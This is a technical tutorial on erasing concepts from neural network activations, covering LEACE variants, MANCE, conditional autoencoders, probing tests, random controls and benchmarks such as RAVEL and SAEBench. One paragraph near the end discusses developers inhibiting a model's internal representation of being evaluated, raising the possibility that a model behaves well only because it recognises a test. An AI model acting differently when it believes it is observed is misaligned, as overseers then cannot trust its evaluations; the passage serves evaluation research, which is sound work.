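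The random control doesn't rule this out. Part of speech occupies fewer than 20 of the thousands of directions, and the same number of random directions contains very little of the variance. The part-of-speech directions probably contain much more. A fairer control would delete unrelated directions with the same total variance.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses concept scrubbing to test whether translation and semantic parsing models need information about how words group into phrases. The same caution applies if scrubbing lowers these models' performance. *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech. It also suggests scrubbing a model during training, though the model might then learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

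### Free-form and oracle LEACE

LEACE subtracts g times a linear estimate of how much of the concept is present. EleutherAI derived a smaller edit, oracle LEACE, which uses the true label z instead of an estimate. For a yes/no concept that a fraction p of the examples have, it is

x′ = x − g(z − p)

Free-form LEACE, also from EleutherAI, may use any function of the activation but no label. If f(x) is the probability that an example with activation x has the concept, the edit is

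x′ = x − g · p(1 − p)(f(x) − p) / Var(f)

The scaling makes the average estimate differ by exactly 1 between the two classes, which is a nonlinear version of the distortionless constraint. Like LEACE, both variants make the class means equal, and neither is guaranteed to hide the concept from nonlinear readers.

The oracle's advantage over LEACE grows with the noise in the filter's estimate. The oracle's average squared change is p(1 − p)|g|², and LEACE's is larger by |g|² times the noise power in its filter's output. For balanced classes with means five standard deviations apart, the oracle's change is 0.25|g|² and LEACE's is slightly larger, at 0.29|g|². With means one standard deviation apart, the oracle's change is the same but LEACE's is 1.25|g|². The change for free-form LEACE is between the two or equal to LEACE's.

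The main difficulty with free-form LEACE is estimating f in many dimensions, for which EleutherAI suggests a neural network. A poor estimate can still give linear guardedness if the editor rescales the network's output so that its class means differ by 1 on the fitting data. The edited class means are then equal however inaccurate the network is, and inaccuracy only makes the edit larger.

More seriously, oracle LEACE can add information about the concept, because its edit depends on the label. Suppose the classes are balanced, and an entry is 0 in 80% of the texts without the concept and 1 in the other 20%, with the proportions reversed for texts with the concept. Before the edit, the best classifier using this entry is right 80% of the time. The class means are 0.2 and 0.8, so the oracle adds 0.3 to every text without the concept and subtracts 0.3 from every text with it. The entry is then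 0.3 or 1.3 in texts without the concept, and −0.3 or 0.7 in texts with it. Both classes now average 0.5, but a classifier that uses the exact value is right every time.

EleutherAI saw this effect in preliminary experiments, where networks trained from scratch on oracle-edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The subtraction that backfired in the same way on He and colleagues' X-rays differs from oracle LEACE only by a constant shift.

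EleutherAI therefore recommends the oracle mainly for frozen models, which can't adapt to the traces it leaves. The other two edits depend only on the activation, so they can't add information about the concept.

### Suppressing an output

Another approach is to leave the activation unchanged and train the network to keep the concept out of its output. *Hidden not Deleted* tested this in its small autoencoders, where features A and B have opposite directions. It penalised B's output while keeping the encoder, the part that produces the activation, fixed. Afterwards, using the output to detect B gave an AUROC of 0.505, almost exactly chance.

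They then restored only the bias added to B's score before the final ReLU, and the average AUROC over 100 networks rose to 0.815. Training had made the bias so negative that nearly every score fell below zero, where ReLU outputs zero. The scores were still generally higher when B was present, and with the original bias these differences passed through the ReLU again. Recovery was incomplete, since at a false positive rate of about 1%, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

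A larger output doesn't necessarily mean the concept has returned. Replacing the final ReLU with an absolute value also increased B's output, but that output responded more strongly to A than to B, and the AUROC was 0.159.

The network's design also affects recovery. With an additional trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. GELU is a smooth nonlinearity that doesn't cut off all negative scores. With GELU, suppression reduced the output to about a twentieth of its size but left the AUROC at 0.851, so multiplying the output by 20 would give a working detector.

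When the encoder could train at the same rate as the rest of the network, the activation itself changed. The length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501. The AUROC of a linear probe on the activation fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Some information about B remained, because a nonlinear classifier, boosted decision trees, still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding noise a tenth of the activation's original size reduced the trees' AUROC to 0.502.

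B's direction still shrank to a length of 0.0025 when the experimenters dropped the penalty on B's output and trained only the other 15 outputs. It kept its full length when B never appeared in the training inputs, and training on B's output alone reduced it only to 0.176. B interferes with the other outputs, so shrinking its direction lowers their errors. An adaptive beamformer nulls an interferer for much the same reason.

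Training on other tasks might therefore help to remove a concept, but B was independent of the other features. Gender helps to predict profession in many data sets, so training a network to predict profession could instead strengthen its representation of gender.

### MANCE: staying close to natural activations

To hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier, an edit has to give all classes the same distribution of activations, not just the same mean. *LEACE* conjectures that doing this without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arise. In the worst case, the activation could contain the concept in encrypted form. Nonlinear erasers therefore work against a particular classifier or measure of dependence, and experimenters have to test whether the result holds for others.

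MANCE trains a neural network to detect the concept and uses its gradient to decide how to move each activation. The gradient can point towards activations that no real input produces, where later layers may behave unpredictably. Avitan assumes that natural activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the full space. Each round of MANCE has three steps:

1. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among unedited activations, and compute the main directions in which they vary.
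2. Project the gradient onto these directions, giving more weight to those in which the neighbours vary more.
3. Move the activation along the result, by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The method runs for 60 rounds and retrains the detector every eight.

The weighting in the second step resembles Haufe and colleagues' rule that multiplying a filter by the covariance turns it into a direction. The gradient acts as a filter, and weighting by the neighbours' variance would apply the rule exactly, with a local covariance. MANCE weights by the standard deviation instead, which goes halfway. (This comparison is an addition to the paper.)

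Avitan tested MANCE in 119 settings. The 39 text settings pair each of 13 language models with each of three concepts, and the 80 image settings use the 40 CelebA attributes. Each setting also has control concepts to preserve, such as profession when removing gender. The table covers the text settings. Leakage is the number of percentage points by which a newly trained neural network beats guessing the more common class when predicting the removed concept. It is averaged over the settings in which accuracy on the control concept fell by no more than the stated limit. The full method first applies LEACE and deletes the two directions in which the class variances differ most.

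| Edit | Leakage, limit of 1 point | Settings within limit | Leakage, limit of 5 points | Settings within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| LEACE and two variance directions | 9.6 | 30 | 8.9 | 38 |
| Full method without the manifold constraint | 5.7 | 20 | 10.0 | 32 |
| Full method | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 38 |

These are large improvements, but the protocol favours methods that run in rounds. For each such method, Avitan reports the round with the lowest leakage on the test data. With up to 60 rounds to choose from, some will have low leakage by chance, whereas LEACE produces only one result. The version without the manifold constraint also used one step size for all activations instead of adapting it to each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the manifold.

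Correlated concepts remain difficult to separate. When the controls were the five image attributes most correlated with the target, the full method stayed within the 1-point limit for only 19 of the 40 attributes. With a 5-point limit, it did so for 38, with an average leakage of 2.5 points. When the controls were the five least correlated attributes, it stayed within the 1-point limit for 39.

MANCE is also much slower than LEACE, taking about eight minutes for one data set compared with four seconds. Editing a new activation requires another search for neighbours, so the user has to keep the original activations.

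Even linear guardedness is no longer guaranteed, because the rounds that follow LEACE can move the class means apart again. Fitting LEACE again to the final activations would restore equal means on the fitting data. This second edit couldn't add information about the concept, because it depends only on those activations. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Erasure with a conditional autoencoder

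Simai and colleagues replace the activation instead of moving it in small steps. Their encoder turns the activation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the original activation from the code and the concept's label. Since the label supplies the concept, the code only needs to contain the rest of the activation's information. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on statistical dependence between the code and the concept.

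In the earlier example with ±1 and ±3, the code can store just the sign of the entry, which is independent of the concept. The decoder then recovers the entry exactly from the sign and the label. A projection would have to delete the whole entry, including its sign.

Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the concept, the code retains as much information about the activation as any independent code can. The theorem assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth preserving, which isn't true of gender and profession. It also doesn't establish whether training will achieve perfect reconstruction and full independence. LEACE makes the class means equal by construction, but here the user has to check that the code is independent of the concept.

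Tests on new tweets in two dialects of English suggest that the code is almost, but not completely, independent of dialect. A statistical test found no dependence in 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but detected it in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. With unedited BERT activations, the test detected dependence in every sample, even at the smallest sample size.

The code seems to preserve more of the other information than earlier methods did. On the BERT biographies, it reduced a neural network's accuracy on gender to 54.7%, compared with 53.7% for guessing, and retained 72.3% accuracy on profession. Training for 200 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 500 gave 60.4% on gender and 76.3% on profession. With Saillenfest and Lemberger's projection, accuracy was 55.9% on gender and only 65.5% on profession, although they used a different probe. Simai and colleagues' figures are also somewhat optimistic,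 because they trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off.

The code can be used to train a new classifier, but a frozen layer can't take it as input, so the decoder has to turn it back into an activation. If the code were truly independent of the concept, and the decoder used the same concept value for every input, the decoded activation would be independent of the concept too. But later layers are sensitive to reconstruction errors. In a Qwen model, replacing the final activation at every step raised the perplexity of the generated text, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the original model, from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding without changing the concept did similar damage, so the damage came from reconstruction. In a Llama model, replacing activations to change gender raised perplexity from 2.28 to 8.97.

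Simai and colleagues avoid most of this damage by adding only the difference between two decoded activations to the original, one with the new concept value c′ and one with the old value c:

x′ = x + β[D(x, c′) − D(x, c)]

Here D(x, c) is the activation that the decoder produces from x's code and the value c, and β sets the strength of the edit. With β = 1, perplexity in the Llama model was only 2.46. But the edited activation is then D(x, c′) plus x − D(x, c), the part of the original that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. That part reaches the next layer unedited and may still contain information about gender, so erasure would no longer be guaranteed even if the code were perfectly independent of gender.

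## Testing whether the concept is gone and the others are intact

The LEACE guarantee covers only the fitting data, so whoever makes the edit has to measure whether the concept is also missing from new activations, and what else the edit changed. Probes take the least effort, so they are the best place to start. Tests of the model's behaviour can follow once the probe scores are acceptable.

### Probing for what remains

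A linear probe trained on the data used to fit LEACE scores at chance by construction. This is true whether LEACE was fitted to 50 labelled examples or 50,000, even though an edit fitted to 50 leaves far more of the concept in new text. Scoring the same probe on new data doesn't help, because it gives the same prediction for every input. The test needs three separate sets of examples: one to fit the edit, one to train the probe and one to score it.

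He and colleagues split their data this way, keeping all images of each person in the same part. On their face photographs, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE and 0.54 to 0.55 on new data, while a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

A probe score near chance means little unless the same kind of probe finds the concept easily in unedited activations. Distinguishing 52% accuracy from 50% with reasonable confidence also takes at least 2,500 balanced test examples. With n such examples, luck typically moves the accuracy by 0.5/√n, which is one percentage point when n is 2,500.

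A linear probe can miss differences in spread, so the editor should train a nonlinear one as well. Even if both score at chance, a different kind of probe might still find the concept. Training several kinds and reporting the strongest is safer, but with a small validation set the editor can pick the wrong one. For one set of X-ray activations, He and colleagues used validation scores to choose between a linear probe and a neural network. The chosen probes had an AUROC of 0.65 among images with the same diagnosis, but the neural network alone had 0.73. The editor also needs to train new probes after every change to the edit because, as Avitan points out, removing the easiest signal can expose another that a retrained network will find.

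A harder test uses data from another source, such as dialogue for an edit fitted to biographies. If the concept's direction differs in the new data, the edit leaves part of the concept behind, as in the earlier example with four kinds of text. The probe should be trained on edited dialogue, since one trained on biographies might fail only because it uses the wrong direction. A high score can be misleading if the labels differ between sources, for example if one takes gender from names and the other from pronouns. New patients or new faces from the same collection are a weaker test, because the cameras and the labelling stay the same.

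The editor should also probe within groups that share the task label, such as men and women who are all professors. An overall score mixes what the activation reveals about gender directly with what it reveals through profession. If b is again the difference in the task's rate between examples with and without the concept, the task label alone predicts the concept with an AUROC of

1/2 + |b|/2

He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling. A probe that scores above it must be using information beyond the task label, but a probe that scores below it may be using such information too. On the X-rays after LEACE, the best chest-tube probe scored below the ceiling overall but could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. Each group needs its own score, because an average can hide a group in which the concept is easy to detect. Because of the incompatibility theorem, chance-level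 performance is not always a realistic target here.

### Checking behaviour

To test whether the model still uses gender, the editor can compare the odds of "he" over "she" after prompts about different professions, with and without the edit. Later layers may still rebuild gender from other words in ways that only prompts outside the test would reveal. Damage to other concepts can also change the odds, so a change does not prove that the edit removed gender.

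To check for such damage, Elazar and colleagues delete a property from BERT's activations, attach its true value as a learned vector of 32 numbers, and retrain the output layer. If accuracy at predicting words recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop. When they deleted coarse part of speech, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%, then recovered to 97.3% after they added it back. When they deleted dependency labels, accuracy fell to 7.1% and recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had deleted more than the labels.

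The fair comparison is with an unedited model given the same additions, which scored 3 to 4 points above the original. By that standard, fine part of speech didn't fully recover either, at 92.7%. The check retrains the output layer, so it can also miss damage of the form g(wᵀu).

### Listing the filter's responses

Antenna engineers plot an array's response over all angles because a filter with a perfect null at one angle can have a large response at another. The equivalent for an edit is to compute the response wᵀu for every known concept direction u and sort the results by size. This response determines how much the edit damages each concept.

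In the earlier example with cat, happy and sleepy, suppose that sleepy is too rare to affect S. The three filters for removing cat then respond as follows:

| Edit | Response to happy | Response to sleepy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LEACE | 0.089 | 1.11 |
| SPLINCE | 0 | 1.2 |

Protecting happy doubles the damage to sleepy, and an editor who tested only happy would never notice.

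The vectors of a sparse autoencoder can serve as a long list of directions. This kind of network splits an activation into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once, and rebuilds the activation by adding up one vector per active feature. Even with 65,000 vectors, a single matrix multiplication gives all the responses. The top of the list will probably include versions of the target, and someone has to read example texts to separate these from collateral damage. Multiplying each response by the feature's typical strength then shows which concepts lose most when they occur.

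Some responses will be large by chance. A random direction of length 1 typically gives a response of |w|/√d. For a filter of length 1.2 in 768 dimensions, that is 0.043, and the largest response among 65,000 random directions would be about 0.19. Responses well above 0.19 are worth investigating.

A large response does harm only if a later layer also reads the activation along g. The editor can therefore list rᵀg for each filter r in the input weights of later layers, then look for large entries in both this list and the first. Both lists are adapted from array practice, and nobody appears to have tested them on concept erasure.

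An autoencoder's features can miss concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites earlier work in which repeated training runs of the same autoencoder shared only about 30% of their features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem, absorption. Since every pig is a mammal, an autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by leaving "mammal" off whenever "pig" is active. It is safer to combine feature lists from several autoencoders and add directions estimated from labelled data for the concepts that matter most.

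### Amplification and model loss

The listing leaves out concepts that nobody has found. The edit's amplification, |g||w|, partly makes up for this, because a high value means that the edit enlarges some differences between activations, whatever they represent.

The change in the model's loss on ordinary text is a broader measure. Karvonen and colleagues express such changes as a fraction called loss recovered:

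(H* − H₀)/(H − H₀)

H is the loss of the unmodified model, H* the loss with replaced activations, and H₀ the loss with all the activations at that layer set to zero. This fraction can make a damaging edit look harmless. If the loss is 2 without the edit, 2.2 with it and 12 with zeroed activations, the edit scores 98%, even though an increase of 0.2 may be serious. The raw increase, H* − H, is more useful. Elazar and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures changes across the whole predicted distribution and not just in the probability of the correct word.

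Average loss can hide harm to rare concepts, so the editor should measure loss separately on texts that express the concepts at the top of the response list.

### Controls

A higher loss can mean that the model needed the concept or that the edit damaged other information. The random control in amnesic probing deletes the same number of directions as the real edit, but like the control in concept scrubbing, it doesn't match the size of the change. If the average variance is 1 per dimension and the concept's direction has a variance of 25, deleting a random direction typically moves the activations only a fifth as far as deleting the concept's direction by plain projection.

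For an edit of the form I − gwᵀ, the editor can match the change exactly by keeping the filter and subtracting its output along a random direction h of the same length as g:

x′ = x − h·wᵀ(x − μ)

Every activation then moves exactly as far as it does under the real edit, but the component along g stays almost unchanged. If both edits harm the model equally, the size of the change is enough to explain the harm. This control is derived from the edit's formula, and no published work has tested it.

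Comparing the real edit with a single random direction isn't enough. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) warns that a lucky draw can lead to a false claim that a feature is irrelevant. In its experiments on whether one sentence follows from another, keeping just three random dimensions sometimes preserved the model's full accuracy and sometimes made it much lower. *LEACE* draws a new random subspace for each batch of text and averages the losses, which gives a stable mean but doesn't show the spread. Testing 19 random directions separately is more informative. If the real edit were no different from them, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20.

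Random directions can also change a model's behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo language model towards or away from a category labelled SOCIAL. A random direction lowered the SOCIAL rate by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that control, steering along the trained direction raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering against it lowered the rate by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the same effects would be about +17 and −24 points, which would make the direction seem better at suppressing the category than at promoting it. The experiment used only one random direction, so even the corrected figures depend on which one was drawn.

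Random directions rarely resemble natural variation, so erasing a real concept is a useful second control. The editor chooses an unrelated concept with a similar frequency, variance and distance between class means, erases it by the same method and repeats the tests. Past tense might be a suitable control for gender. If erasing tense changes the odds of "he" over "she" as much as erasing gender does, the change can't be attributed to the removal of gender in particular.

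AI developers need such controls when they suppress a concept to evaluate a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's testing, has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. If a model behaves worse after these representations are inhibited, it may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, or the inhibition may have damaged something else. Inhibiting matched random directions and an unrelated concept for comparison, and testing the model's ordinary abilities, would help to tell these explanations apart.

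### Benchmarks that score removal and preservation together

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of a thing without changing the others. The data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test "continent", the experimenter gives a language model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the part of the activation thought to encode continent with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. The cause score is the share of such prompts on which the answer switches to the new value, here Asia. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. For example, the model should still answer that people in Paris speak French. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

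An editor can apply this test to an erasure filter. Erasure replaces the filter's estimate of the concept with the average, and a swap replaces it with the estimate from a second input:

x₁ + g·wᵀ(x₂ − x₁)

If w also responds to language, the swap moves the activation too far or not far enough along g when the two cities' languages differ, which can lower either score.

The table gives disentanglement scores for Llama 2 7B, in per cent. The adversarial probe finds a subspace whose removal makes the attribute hard to predict linearly, so it is the closest of these methods to concept erasure. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace directly from examples of successful swaps, and its multi-task version also learns to leave other attributes unchanged.

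| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that does nothing averages 50% if the model answers every prompt correctly to begin with. Its isolation score is 100% and its cause score is 0, so the two scores need separate limits. Some failures may also come from the model rather than the method, since none of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude.

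SAEBench includes a version of RAVEL for autoencoders, in which a trained mask selects the features to swap. Karvonen and colleagues scored 0.87 on it with a supervised method that serves as a reference for what is achievable. More recent autoencoders score well below that. Chanin measured 0.706 for one with 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for an autoencoder trained on whitened activations from the same model and layer, with a cause score of 0.698 and an isolation score of 0.736.

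The gap between 0.706 and 0.717 is too small to attribute to whitening, since the second figure has a standard deviation of 0.009 between training runs. Cause scores are even noisier. Chanin reran the benchmark on a fixed autoencoder with different random seeds and found that two single-run scores must differ by 0.075 for the cause score, but only 0.004 for the overall score, before the difference is reliable.

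SAEBench's targeted probe perturbation uses probes instead of the model's answers. The experimenter trains one probe per class, such as each of several professions, and finds the autoencoder features that matter most to one of them. Setting these features to zero should lower that probe's accuracy and leave the others' unchanged, and the score is the difference between the drops in accuracy. A related test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe that has learned to confuse profession with gender and measures how far deleting the gender features corrects it.

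Chanin advises against using targeted probe perturbation or spurious correlation removal to evaluate autoencoders. With 50 features deleted, targeted probe perturbation scores averaged 0.094, but a difference between two runs was reliable only if it reached 0.083. With 500 deleted, scores fell as the autoencoders trained. On synthetic activations with known directions, the score for ten deleted features had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how accurately the autoencoders had recovered those directions. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

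Although this evidence is about ranking autoencoders, it still makes sense to compare a single edit's damage to the target with its damage to other concepts. The editor can apply the edit instead of zeroing features and record how each probe's accuracy changes. Probes trained before the edit show what a frozen layer would lose, and probes trained on the edited activations show what information is left.

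### An acceptance table

The edit in this table and all the numbers are invented. LEACE, fitted to 50,000 labelled biographies, removes gender from one 768-dimensional layer of a language model. The user wants to hide gender from linear classifiers and the model's later layers. The test samples are balanced, so guessing is 50% accurate.

| Test | Limit | Result | Verdict | Step to revisit after a failure |
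|---|---|---|---|---|
| New linear probe, new biographies | 55% | 53% | Pass | Estimation: more labels, and the same data for g and S |
| New neural network, new biographies | None set | 71% | Report only | Application: use a nonlinear eraser |
| New linear probe, dialogue | 55% | 64% | Fail | Width: estimate g in each source and delete more directions |
| New linear probe, worst profession | 60% | 57% | Pass | Correlated concepts: reconsider removing g or c |
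| Factor by which a stereotype changes the odds of "he" | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.04 | Pass | Application: edit more layers, refitting each in turn |
| Largest response to another concept | 0.2 | 0.41, parenthood | Fail | Protection: add a constraint for that concept |
| Amplification | 1.5 | 1.2 | Pass | Protection: relax or drop constraints |
| Rise in loss, bits per byte | 0.01 | 0.004 | Pass | Width: delete fewer directions |
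| Largest effect of any control on the odds of "he", relative to the edit's | 25% | 10% | Pass | Estimation: check whether errors in S make the edit too large |

By the earlier estimate, 55% is about the lowest limit this many labels allow. The neural network's 71% accuracy would rule out the edit if the user also had to hide gender from nonlinear classifiers.

The editor should fix the failure on dialogue first, because deleting a second direction changes the whole edit, and the response to parenthood may shrink or grow before any constraint is in place. For the wider edit, the listing uses the length of u − Pu instead of wᵀu. If protecting parenthood then pushes the amplification above 1.5, partial protection is a reasonable compromise. The editor must rerun every test after each repair and make the final decision on a previously unused test set, because an edit chosen after many attempts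 may only suit the old test set.
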